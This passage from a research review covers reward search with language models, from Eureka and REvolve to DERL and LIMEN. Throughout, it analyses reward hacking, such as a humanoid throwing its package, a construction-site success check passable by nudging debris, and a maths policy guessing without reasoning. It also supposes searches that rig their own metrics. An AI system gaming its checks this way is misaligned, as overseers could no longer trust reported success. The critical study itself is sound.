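Both studies judge the finished policy. Another approach checks whether the reward itself ranks examples of behaviour in the same order as people do. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) propose such a measure for practitioners in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. Lee and colleagues cite that paper to support judging whole trajectories, though they rate videos one at a time because GPT-4.1 accepts only a limited number of images.

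Suppose, for example, that a person ranks four attempts at the package task from best to worst: pushing with both hands, shoving with the torso, throwing, and falling over before reaching the box. F puts the three successful attempts above the fall, so it matches the person's ranking on three of the six pairs and ties the other three. A reward that also gives credit for hand contact could order all six correctly. Adding an attempt that stops short of the target would expose the reward that favours doing so, because that reward would rank the unfinished delivery above the finished one.

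A check like this needs no training run, but it can only cover behaviour that someone thought to include. Before Eureka's humanoid threw the box, a person drawing up examples might not have thought of throwing. The check would be most useful if people repeated it with videos of the latest policy.

### Whether better rewards close the gap

In every example here, a fixed F misses part of what was intended, such as the water in the kettle or the robot's gait. But a reward that raises F doesn't necessarily make the robot behave worse in other respects.

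In the per-task results from Lee and colleagues, Eureka beat the human-written reward on F in eight of the 16 tasks, and it got a higher rating for instruction-following in all eight. With the human-written reward, the arm rolled a ball to its goal in 37% of attempts and was rated 0.04, while with Eureka's reward it succeeded in 97% and was rated 1.00. Even the policy that threw the package was rated higher than the human-written reward's policy, which never delivered the box. This is a rough test, and part of the agreement is built in, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to consider whether the robot reached the goal. But a robot has to be able to do a task before it can do it as instructed, so as long as failure is the main problem, better rewards also improve instruction-following.

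That stops once F is close to its maximum. In the LiftPegUpright task, an arm has to stand a peg on its end, and both the human-written reward and Eureka's produced a success rate of 1.00. For instruction-following, the human-written reward got 0.96 and Eureka's got 0.46. The paper doesn't describe what the arm trained on Eureka's reward did differently, and with so few ratings the difference could be smaller than it looks. Still, the result fits the theory section's point about policies that tie on F.

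The gap is also harder to notice when the success rate is high. On the package task, the human-written reward clearly failed, with a success rate of zero. Eureka's reached 95%, so the task looks solved until someone watches the video.

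## Experiments that replace the hand-written metric

The humanoid could pass by throwing its package because the human-written success check measured only the box's position. A stricter check would help, but Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that asking for one creates a chicken-and-egg problem, since people who could write a good measure of success could arguably write a good reward just as easily and wouldn't need Eureka. Several groups have tried replacing F in the search with alternatives such as human raters, metrics written by a language model, or a comparison of past attempts.

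### Is a good metric as hard to write as a good reward?

One line of code can check whether a drawer is open, yet the policy trained on the human-written reward seldom opened it. Checking whether a task is done is often much easier than guiding an untrained arm to do it.

A robot also would not learn to balance or to turn a latch from the hand-written metrics for two of the three tasks that Hazra and colleagues chose. For a humanoid that has to run, the metric is the average forward speed over 1,000 steps, or zero if the robot falls before the end. For a five-fingered hand that has to open a door, the metric is 1 if the hand opens it within 50 steps, drops steadily to 0.5 at 400 steps, and is 0 if the door stays shut.

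Their third task, driving a simulated car, fits the objection better. The metric gives full marks for speeds around 9 to 10.5 metres per second, scores how close the car stays to the planned route, and penalises collisions. The experts' reward has terms for the same speed range and the route, plus distance to obstacles and smooth steering, so someone who has written the metric has already written about half of the reward.

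The metric also isn't very good, because it can give similar scores to drivers that few passengers would rate as nearly equal. Hazra and colleagues also trained cars in a new environment with heavier traffic. A human driver completed all 1,000 steps there and scored 0.75. The car trained on REvolve's best reward scored 0.68, although its drives lasted only 135 steps on average before a collision or a speed violation ended them.

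### Ratings from pairs of videos

REvolve still has GPT-4 write the rewards but replaces F with human judgments. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards and the system trains a policy on each. Ten people then each watch 20 pairs of video clips, which last 30 to 40 seconds per clip. For each pair, they choose the better clip or call a tie, and tick boxes for what the robot did well and what it should improve. A full search takes 1,400 comparisons.

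The Elo system, best known for ranking chess players, turns these choices into numbers. Every policy starts with a rating of 1500. If policies A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A) / 400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where E_A is A's expected result and the actual result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the two policies have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. A policy rated 1600 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1500, so a win raises its rating by about 12 points and a loss lowers it by about 20. The raters never have to give an absolute score, which would be hard to keep consistent as the policies improve.

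Eureka builds only on the best reward from the last batch, whereas REvolve can also reuse useful terms from rewards that were not the best. REvolve keeps its rewards in 13 groups and adds a new reward to a group if the reward's rating is at least the group's average. GPT-4 makes each new reward by changing one term of an existing reward or combining terms from two, and its prompt includes the boxes that people ticked for those existing rewards.

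Hazra and colleagues ran both search methods twice, once with human ratings and once with the hand-written metric. People who had not taken part in the searches then compared the best policies, with these Elo ratings:

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with human ratings | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with the metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
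| Eureka with human ratings | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with the metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Experts' reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The Elo formula implies that people would prefer a policy from a search using human ratings to one from the same search using the metric in 57% to 67% of comparisons. The true preference could be stronger, because Elo ratings that start equal need many comparisons to diverge. But each method had only two random seeds, since one generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs.

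The experts' reward came last every time, even in driving, where the researchers had tuned its four weights against the metric. However, they list 17 settings of those weights, while a REvolve search tries 112 rewards.

More surprisingly, the searches with human ratings also scored higher on the hand-written metrics than the searches that were optimising those metrics. If the raters had wanted something different from what the metrics measured, we would expect the metric scores to suffer. It seems more likely that the raters wanted roughly what the metrics measured, and that they gave GPT-4 better information. For example, a rater can tick a box to tell GPT-4 that the steering is jerky, which it couldn't learn from a low score alone.

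The raters didn't entirely replace the written standard. The driving prompt includes a "performance metric" in words: drive without crashing, smoothly, at 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second, and as close to the centre of the road as possible. So people had already told GPT-4 most of what they meant by good driving before the raters watched any videos.

New raters can reveal quirks in the first group's judgments, but not a mistake that anyone would make after watching a short clip. A car that drives well for 40 seconds and crashes in the second minute could get high ratings from both groups.

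### Metrics that a language model writes

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, remove people from the search itself. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a written description of the robot and its surroundings and a one-sentence objective. It works as follows:

1. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, writes eight rewards, and the system trains and tests a policy on each.
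2. The model reasons about what good performance would look like, proposes a metric, and writes code that calculates it and ranks the policies. It does this three times, which gives three judges.
3. The judges vote on the best reward, and the model writes eight variations of the winner.
4. The system repeats the training, voting and rewriting for five rounds, with the same three judges.

LEARN-Opt therefore writes its own F, but it cannot change F once the search is under way. It bases F on text that people supplied, which sometimes contains the formula in words. For example, the drawer task's description defines the drawer as open when its joint position is greater than 0.35, and the description of a task where a cart balances a pole defines upright as an angle of zero. In such cases the model only has to translate a human standard into code.

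To check the results, Cardenoso and Caarls scored the final policies with metrics they wrote themselves. They also ran a version of LEARN-Opt in which these metrics replaced the judges. The table gives averages over ten searches, tested with random seeds that the searches had not used.

| Task and human metric | Simulator's default reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt, own metrics | LEARN-Opt, human metrics |
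|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Drawer: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The last two columns are the fairest test of the model's metrics, because only the source of the metric differs. The source made almost no difference on the humanoid and the drawer, but the human metrics were clearly better on the quadcopter and the ant. They also made the ant's results much more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between searches from 2.50 to 0.41. Some of the model's metrics had probably been selecting poor rewards for the ant.

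Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that LEARN-Opt does as well as Eureka or better without a human metric. They base this mainly on the best of ten searches for each task, where LEARN-Opt beat the default reward on four of the five tasks. Averaged over the ten searches, it did worse than the default on all five. They also used the human metrics to pick the best search, so someone without such a metric would have no equally good way to pick it.

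Human metrics also affected the design. To decide how many judges to use, the researchers measured how often the vote agreed with the human metrics on 150 sets of results from the ant, humanoid and drawer tasks. Agreement improved with more judges, up to three, and got worse when each judge used more metrics. This is a sensible way to tune the system, but it means the researchers tuned it on three of the five tasks they used to test it.

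LEARN-Opt's lead over Eureka on the drawer task probably has little to do with metrics. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's poor result to a gap between the objective and the source code it received as context, while LEARN-Opt had a clear description.

Voting can correct an odd choice by one judge, but the same model writes all three judges from the same text, so a misleading description could make all three wrong. Cardenoso and Caarls could notice such an error only because they had human metrics to compare with, and human metrics can have flaws too. Their drawer metric counts the time steps at which the drawer is open by at least 0.35, and according to the task description the simulation resets once the opening exceeds 0.39. If it also resets during tests, an arm that stops at 0.37 and waits will outscore one that pulls the drawer all the way out.

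### Ranking old attempts before training

Training a policy on every candidate reward takes the most compute in these searches. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, a system that tests a revised reward on old attempts before training on it. GPT-4 writes the first reward, and CARD trains a policy on it and stores some of the attempts. When GPT-4 revises the reward, CARD calculates what each stored attempt would have earned under the new code. If 80% of the successful attempts earn more than the failed ones, CARD trains a policy on the new reward. Otherwise it skips the training and sends GPT-4 the attempts that the reward ranked wrongly.

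This test relies on the benchmark's success flags to identify which attempts succeeded, although Sun and colleagues write that it needs no "ground-truth reward". The flags are F applied to single attempts. GPT-4 also receives the success rate during training, much as it does in Eureka. CARD therefore still uses F, but with less computation. If a flag were wrong, CARD's feedback would lead GPT-4 to rank attempts in the wrong order, and the final scores would not show the error because they use the same success criterion.

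On 12 manipulation tasks, CARD matched or beat Eureka, Text2Reward and a version of Language to Rewards. It used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per task, compared with Eureka's 663,000. Most of the reduction comes from writing one reward at a time for three rounds, whereas Eureka wrote 16 at a time for six. In such a short search, the ranking test can skip only one or two training runs. But it also improves the feedback, and success rates dropped on the three tasks where Sun and colleagues removed that part.

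The test has a weakness that follows from its formula. Successful attempts often end early, so Sun and colleagues compare the reward per step:

(1 / length of the attempt) × Σ γᵗ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, whatever the robot does. With γ at 0.99, a success that takes 100 steps scores about 0.63 and a failure that lasts 500 steps scores about 0.20. This useless reward passes the test because the discount lowers the average of longer attempts. A robot trained on it would collect more reward by never finishing. If CARD leaves out the discount in practice, both attempts average 1 and the reward correctly fails the test.

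In one printed example, where an arm has to unlock a door, GPT-4 responded to the ranking feedback by writing its own success check. The new code gives a reward of 10 if the lock is close to its goal position and the gripper is neither fully open nor fully closed. The task doesn't mention the gripper, so GPT-4 had added a condition for success, but only in the reward. The benchmark still used its own flags to determine whether the door was unlocked, and by that measure the success rate rose significantly.

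### Systems that write their own tasks

In all of these experiments, people chose the task. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) leaves that choice to language models too. The system starts from three task descriptions written by people and keeps an archive of the tasks it has tried. One model reads some of the archive and proposes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. Another writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate success check. A third compares the task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't new in an interesting way. The system then trains a small wheeled robot, modelled on R2D2, on the remaining tasks.

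If the robot passes the success check, the system adds the task to the archive as a success. If the robot fails, the system returns the task to the model that wrote the code, and the model can change the reward or simplify the world. The same model wrote the success check, so the robot could pass on the next try because it had learned more or because the test had become easier.

The reason for letting a model judge interest comes from *OMNI* (2023), an earlier system by some of the same researchers. The paper argues that an open-ended world contains infinitely many possible tasks, and that nobody has managed to define numerically which are worthwhile. Language models have learned a sense of what is worthwhile from human writing, so OMNI uses them to judge the tasks. Faldor and colleagues add that earlier attempts to optimise a numerical definition of interest led to pathological results.

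In one run with training, the robot completed 16 tasks and failed six, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. In a longer run of 200 rounds, the researchers skipped training and assumed the robot could solve every task. The tasks soon included moving platforms, buttons and levers, none of which were in the original three tasks.

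One task from the longer run shows how a success check can go wrong. The robot must clear a construction site by putting 15 pieces of debris into the right bins, while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator, and then return to its starting point. The code counts a piece as picked up once the robot has touched it, and as placed once the piece has touched the correct bin. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. A robot that nudged each piece against the side of its bin and drove back to the start would pass the check.

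Faldor and colleagues consider the success check harder to exploit than the reward, because the robot doesn't learn from it. In the construction site task, however, a robot would learn from the check, because the reward adds a bonus of 100 under exactly the same condition. A mistake in that condition affects both. No robot trained on this task in that run, so none could have exploited such a mistake.

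The researchers also asked 50 people to judge whether robots had completed their tasks, and the people agreed with the success checks 72.7% of the time. At that rate, people would dispute about six of the 22 verdicts in the run with training, though some of the disagreement may come from people differing with each other. In 2024, models were not accurate enough at judging success from images, but the Reward Design Agent later used GPT-5 for this.

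OMNI-EPIC produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without the judgement of interest. It also scored higher on a measure of progress that counts new tasks that the robot can learn and that a language model rates as interesting. Its higher score than the version without the judgement of interest is weaker evidence, because the full system selected tasks for being interesting and that version did not.

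The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes two similar generators for robots. In Eurekaverse, a language model writes a series of increasingly hard parkour courses, and RoboGen invents tasks and scenes for training in simulation. Two newer systems generate tasks for language models that act as agents on a computer. In one of them, *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent explores a set of tools and then writes tasks, each with code that checks the answer. The agent then trains on these tasks to improve at real ones that people care about.

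In *Endless Terminals* (2026), a model writes a command-line task and the tests that decide whether the work is done. As an added safeguard, a strong model then tries to solve the task several times. A passing solution shows that the task is possible and that the tests accept at least one answer. It doesn't show that the tests reject bad answers, which the construction site's check fails to do.

In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to build interactive web applications, which have no single correct answer. The standard comes from human experts, whose knowledge is written down as scoring rubrics to keep the evaluation tied to the task's purpose. A model applies the rubrics to each application.

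### Has the fixed standard disappeared or moved?

| System | What does the job of F? | Who fixed it? | Can the search change it? | How could people notice an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve | Ratings based on pairs of videos | Raters, with tick-boxes that the researchers supplied | No | Fresh raters and hand-written metrics |
| LEARN-Opt | Three model-written metrics that vote | A language model, working from people's descriptions | Not after the first batch | Human metrics applied afterwards |
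| CARD | Success flags, used to rank attempts | The benchmarks' designers | No | Watching the robot |
| OMNI-EPIC | A success check for each task and a model's judgement of interest | Language models, working from people's prompts and three example tasks | The checks, yes; the prompts, no | Asking people whether the robot succeeded |

OMNI-EPIC has the best claim of any system so far to have discovered an objective. It invented the goal of a robot that clears construction sites, which nobody had asked for, and wrote a standard of success for it, as the first test in the opening section requires. The people who wrote the prompt could not have predicted the task, and they have no formula for "interesting" that would have selected it.

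We say that a young scientist chose her own research topic even though she learned from other people which questions are worth asking. Similarly, the fact that the model learned what is interesting from human writing also doesn't by itself show that it isn't choosing for itself.

OMNI-EPIC also has a fixed standard, one level above Eureka's. Eureka varies the rewards and holds the human-written success metric F constant. OMNI-EPIC varies the success checks and holds constant the instruction to find tasks that are learnable and interestingly new. It discards proposals that don't meet that standard, just as Eureka discards rewards that score badly on F. OMNI-EPIC's growing archive changes which tasks count as new, but no step in the system can replace the goal of finding interesting tasks, whereas a scientist can decide halfway through her career that her whole field has been asking the wrong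 questions.

This reply seems right for REvolve, LEARN-Opt and CARD. REvolve gets its standard from raters, LEARN-Opt from a description, and CARD from success flags, and none of them can change its standard once the search has begun. The reply is only partly right for OMNI-EPIC, which creates new goals for individual robots, but within a purpose that people chose.

Replacing the hand-written metric with a model's or a person's judgment also makes the standard harder to inspect. Readers can look at Eureka's printed metrics and see what the one for the kettle leaves out, but they can only infer what a model finds interesting, or what a rater considers good driving, from the behaviour each selects.

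## Use beyond simulated robot benchmarks

Researchers have also tried reward search on real robots, a commercial racing game, a simulated satellite network and the training of language models. In some cases they checked the result against something the search had not optimised, as the second test in the opening section requires. Some searches could also change more than the reward.

### From the simulator to a real robot

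A policy can score well in simulation and fail on hardware for two reasons. A simulated robot can strain its motors or move unnaturally without consequence, and doing so often raises its score. The simulator's friction, masses and other physical values also differ from the real ones, so a policy that depends on them may not work on a real robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapts Eureka to address both problems.

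The first problem comes from Eureka's selection step. F measures task performance in simulation, so if straining the motors raises F, the outer loop will favour rewards without a penalty on motor force. An engineer could add penalties to the finished reward, but would have to define each one by hand, and a penalty that outweighs the task terms can make the robot too cautious. DrEureka instead uses a safety instruction in the task description to prompt the language model for terms that encourage stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the movement. The model then has to balance these against the task terms as it writes the code.

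Selection still depends on the simulated score, which does not count safety terms. Whether the selected reward code contains them therefore depends on the model including them in most of its proposals.

For the second problem, DrEureka trains the policy under many physical settings so that it doesn't rely on any one of them, a technique called domain randomisation. If the settings vary too widely, the policy can't learn the task, so the system first measures how much variation the policy from the reward search can tolerate. For example, it runs that policy at many friction values, with everything else at its default, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. The language model receives a range like this for each parameter and outputs proposals for which parameters to vary and by how much. The system trains a new policy on each proposal.

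Each of these final policies trained under its own physics, so their simulated scores are hard to compare. Ma and colleagues kept all the policies and reported both the best and the average result on real robots.

On the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, DrEureka's policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther over various real terrains than policies from an existing human-designed setup. For a robot hand that turns a cube, the best policy managed nearly 300% more rotations than the human-developed one in the same time. That figure probably overstates the method's advantage a little, because picking the policy that did best on the real hand partly selects for luck. DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task with no human-designed setup to compare against, and the robot stayed up for minutes at a time.

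These results are better evidence than any simulated score because the outer loop had no access to the real robots. But they measure the combined effect of the reward and the physical settings, so the 34% doesn't show how much each contributed.

### A race without a success metric

In a race, fair driving is harder to measure than winning. Sony AI's racing agent GT Sophy beat top human players of the video game Gran Turismo with a reward that reinforcement-learning experts and game designers had refined over time. Michel Ma (not the Ma of Eureka), Seno and colleagues tried to automate this reward design. They asked their system for an agent that wins races while obeying standard motorsport rules and showing good sportsmanship, and they gave the search no success metric (F).

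In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, each round of the search has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a set of reward functions from the task sentence and a commented list of the game's variables.
2. A filter discards the rewards that agree least with earlier verdicts on pairs of drivers.
3. The system trains an agent on each remaining reward.
4. GPT-4.1 compares the agents two at a time, using video and driving data, and a statistical model turns its choices into a ranking. One of the researchers comments on the winner, and the comment goes into the next prompt.

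The filter scores a reward by taking the number of earlier verdicts it agrees with, subtracting the number it disagrees with, and dividing the result by the total. A reward that agrees with 45 of 60 verdicts scores (45 − 15) / 60 = 0.5. Rejecting rewards before training saves a lot of computation, because a production version of GT Sophy trains for about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. But the verdicts come from GPT-4.1, and if it ranks highly a driving style that people would call unfair, the filter will start to reject fair rewards before any agent trains on them. The researcher comments only on the agent that GPT-4.1 ranked first.

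The standard of success comes partly from the task sentence, partly from GPT-4.1's preferences and partly from one researcher's judgement, which can change during the search. The researchers point out that people often describe what they want imperfectly and refine their expectations as they watch the agents drive. Text2Reward's user also refined their expectations after seeing the Ant lie down the wrong way up.

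Ma and colleagues raced their agents against GT Sophy and a human expert with more than 25 years' experience of the series. They report that the system can produce agents competitive with GT Sophy. They ran the search ten times and took their detailed driving measures from the five best runs, so someone who runs it once should expect worse results. The comparison also covers only one car on one track. GTPlanet's *ChatGPT Could Teach the Next Gran Turismo Sophy How to Race* (2026) describes the work as research, not a product announcement, so the work isn't yet evidence that reward search works in a released game.

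### A satellite reward that won only during the search

Satellites in low orbit move so fast that the links between them keep changing, and each satellite has to choose which neighbour to send a data packet to next. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) applies reward search to this problem in a simulation of the 140-satellite Kepler constellation. The success metric is goodput, the amount of data that reaches its destination per second.

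The search stops once a candidate reward produces higher goodput than the simulator's expert-designed reward. Each candidate is trained for 0.2 seconds of simulated time, or about 35,000 steps. In separate searches, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both found such a reward by the third attempt. The researchers then trained new agents on the selected rewards for one second and tested them without further learning for 12 seconds, while the satellites moved. The table gives averages over ten runs.

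| Reward | Goodput (Mbps) | Delay (ms) | Route length relative to the shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 1,452 | 85.7 | 1.46 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 | 85.1 | 1.49 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 1,324 | 88.4 | 1.57 |

Both generated rewards beat the experts' reward during the search, but in the final test their goodput was about 3% and 9% lower. Results varied enough between runs that both gaps could be due to chance. The longer routes and delays under GPT-5.4's reward are harder to attribute to chance. The selected rewards may have had lucky runs in the search, and a reward that helps most in the first 0.2 seconds may not be the best over a longer period.

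Claude's reward differs considerably from the experts'. It ranks the chosen neighbour against the other available ones, and it penalises every hop and any packet that bounces back and forth between satellites. Goodput doesn't measure any of this directly, but fast links and short routes without loops are common ways to deliver more data. Casas and colleagues can fairly claim to have matched an expert's reward, within the noise, without designing one by hand.

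### Rewards for training language models

Eureka puts the results of each batch in GPT-4's prompt but never retrains GPT-4 on them. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains both the model that proposes the rewards and the policies that learn from them. Those policies are also language models.

In their system, DERL, people supply the pieces of the reward. For ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, g₁ is 1 if the policy completes the task and 0 otherwise. The other three pieces, g₂, g₃ and g₄, are rule-based scores for the steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. A small language model, the proposer, combines the pieces into a formula such as

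g₁ + g₂ × g₃/2 − g₄/3

The inner loop trains a policy on one formula. The policy makes several attempts at each task, and the training algorithm makes the attempts that earned more than the group's average more likely. The outer loop trains the proposer in the same way. The proposer writes eight formulas, the system trains one policy on each, and each policy gets a score v, its success rate on tasks kept aside for validation. The signal for training the proposer on each formula is

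(v − average of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

so the proposer becomes more likely to write formulas whose policies did better than the others.

This process quickly removes rewards that conflict with the metric. In one ALFWorld run, one of the first eight formulas could never be positive and reduced the reward when the policy succeeded. The policy trained on it completed no validation tasks. By the fourth round, the proposer no longer wrote such formulas, and the average validation score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87.

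Validation scores are much less informative about formulas that already work. The formula printed above scored 0.859 in one round and 0.898 in another, a gap about half the range of scores in the fourth round. It subtracts credit for good steps late in an attempt, which seems odd, but with this much noise the term may do nothing useful.

After the search, Cheng and colleagues trained new policies with the selected rewards and tested them on tasks the search had not used. "DERL-base" uses one reward throughout training, while "DERL-full" changes the reward as training proceeds. The mathematics policies were trained on both GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The figures are percentages of tasks completed or problems solved.

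| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (g₁) | 76.6 | 29.7 | 82.6 | 58.8 |
| Plain average of the pieces | 88.1 | 30.5 | 86.5 | 55.8 |
| DERL-base | 91.0 | 65.0 | 87.0 | 60.2 |
| DERL-full | 91.8 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 60.2 |

The best earlier method, which used a hand-designed reward for the steps, reached 56.3% success on the new kinds of ALFWorld task. DERL's gains on these tasks are large and come from a clean test set, although success still means passing the benchmark's own check.

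In mathematics the gains are smaller. Here g₁ is 1 for a correct answer, and the other pieces check for a boxed answer, for markers such as "Step 1" and for the correct answer anywhere in the text. Cheng and colleagues remark that the search runs more steadily in mathematics because the proposer "recognizes" that the outcome reward mainly drives the task. One formula it found fits that description:

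g₁ + 0.5 × g₂ + 0.1 × (g₃ + g₄)

A correct answer with perfect formatting earns 1.7, of which g₁ contributes 1. But "recognizes" is too strong for the evidence. The proposer's only feedback is a score for each formula, and training on those scores could produce these weights without any understanding of mathematics. The outcome term also dominated every formula in the fourth round of the ALFWorld run, so the pattern isn't specific to mathematics.

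g₁ is the success metric applied to a single answer, so if Cheng and colleagues are right, the search moved the reward towards the goal that people had given it. DERL adds 1.4 points to outcome-only training on MATH, where the outcome is already a reliable signal, while DERL-base adds 35 points on new kinds of household task, where success alone is too rare a signal. These results look similar to the theory section's example of the bird, which gained nothing from an extra reward once it could plan far enough ahead.

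In another experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the formatting piece, so it penalised properly boxed answers. The proposer learned to give it a negative weight, which made it reward boxing again. With a smaller policy model, final accuracy on GSM8K dropped only from 79.2% to 77.8%. The search corrected the reversed sign because the metric hadn't changed.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) also uses GSM8K, but it searches over free-form reward code. The language model Kimi K2 wrote 50 rewards over five rounds. The system added each one to three fixed rewards, which check the format and the answer, and rejected any code that would redefine those three. The search therefore couldn't drop the outcome term, as DERL in principle could.

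They ranked the candidate rewards by F1, which they describe as a balance between correct answers and correct format. But every question counts as right, wrong or unreadable, so their F1 equals 2a / (1 + a), where a is the share of right answers. It therefore ranks the rewards in the same order as accuracy would.

The policy answered 43.8% of the questions correctly with the three fixed rewards alone, and 66.0% with five of the generated rewards added. Ahmadi and colleagues chose those five using the same 1,319 test questions that gave the final score, whereas DERL kept its test set out of the search. This biases the result upwards, but hardly by 22 points, since the standard error from sampling the test questions is only about 1.3 points.

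Formatting is a bigger concern. A policy trained on one set of three generated rewards scored 58.5% when the answer had to be inside the right tags and 67.7% when it could appear anywhere. The policy trained on the best set scored 67.3% by the looser standard, so its apparent lead came entirely from formatting. The published comparison doesn't include the policy trained on the fixed rewards alone, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point gain came from better arithmetic.

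The failures in this search come close to what the third test in the opening section is meant to find. One reward penalised the policy whenever the correct answer appeared in its reasoning, to stop it from copying. The policy learned to reason without writing the right number and then guessed, and its F1 fell to 0.105. Another reward gave a large bonus for correct answers after very short reasoning, and the policy learned to give almost no reasoning and an arbitrary number. Both rewards included preferences that F1 doesn't measure, one for not leaking the answer and the other for brevity. Both lowered F1, so the search ranked them near the bottom.

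### Searching over what the agent observes

A good reward helps an agent little if its observations leave out information it needs. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write two programs, one for the reward and one that turns the simulator's raw data into the agent's observations. Their system, LIMEN, tries 30 pairs of programs per search. It trains three agents on each pair and uses their mean success rate as F.

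The researchers designed five tasks and defined success for each. They retrained the best pair ten times from scratch, with these results:

| Task | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | Picking up a blue pyramid | 99% |
| Medium grid | Placing a yellow pyramid next to a green square | 99% |
| Hard grid | Finding a pyramid, which turns into a ball when picked up, and placing the ball next to a hexagon in a world of four rooms | 85% |
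| Go1 | Surviving repeated pushes and staying within 10 cm of the starting point on average | 48% |
| Panda arm | Following a moving target with a mean error below 2 cm | 45% |

Searching for the reward and the observations together was the only approach that didn't fail badly on at least one task. When the search could change only the reward, success was 19% on the medium grid and 1% on the hard one. The default observations on these grids are a small patch of squares that doesn't directly give objects' relative positions. When the search could change only the observations, the Panda arm never succeeded, because a reward for success alone gave it too little to learn from.

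But searching for the reward and observations together isn't always best. On the Panda task, searching for the reward alone reached 70%, compared with 45% for the joint search. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search gave the arm too many observations. The winning program gives it 94 numbers, including predictions of where the target will be.

The pair selected for the Panda scored 67% in the search but 45% in the ten retraining runs with the same training budget. Results also varied from one search to the next. Of five searches on the hard grid, two found pairs that scored 76% and 69%, and the other three never got above 10%. The main results come from the best of the five.

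Jaswal and colleagues note that the rewards resemble those engineers commonly write by hand, with credit for getting closer to the target, bonuses for finishing each stage and penalties for jerky movement. The robots' observations may be harder to use in practice, because the Go1's include the exact force of each push, which a simulator can supply but a real robot might not be able to measure.

### How much the search can change

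The search had much more freedom in some of the six cases than in others, but in all of them people decided what counted as success or who would judge it.

| Case | What the search could change | What counted as success during the search | Who chose that standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERL | Weights and arithmetic on fixed pieces | Success rate on validation tasks | The researchers, using the benchmarks' checks |
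| Ahmadi and colleagues | Code added to three fixed rewards | F1 on GSM8K | The researchers |
| Satellite routing | Reward code | Goodput above the experts' | The researchers |
| Gran Turismo | Reward code | GPT-4.1's choices and one researcher's comments | The researchers, through the task sentence and the choice of judges |
| DrEureka | Reward code and the range of simulated physics | A task score in simulation | The researchers |
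| LIMEN | Reward code and the agent's observations | Mean success rate | The researchers |

The more freedom a search has, the more important it is that it can't influence the metric except by improving the policy. If DrEureka had let the language model choose the physics and scored each policy under that physics, a proposal with high friction and no disturbances could have won by making the test easy. If LIMEN measured the Panda arm's error from the observations that Claude's program produces, a program that always reported zero error would get a perfect score. LIMEN uses a separate success metric, and DrEureka's final policies had to work on real robots.

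No search in this group rewrote its success metric. The Gran Turismo search came closest because its standard, the researcher's idea of good driving, could change between rounds. Any such change would have come from the researcher rather than the search.

These case reports can't show how often reward search works in new settings, because researchers choose which problems to try and are more likely to publish the ones that went well. LIMEN's repeated searches are an exception, and most of them failed on the hard grid. The cases also can't show what a search would do if it could change its own standard, because none of these systems could.
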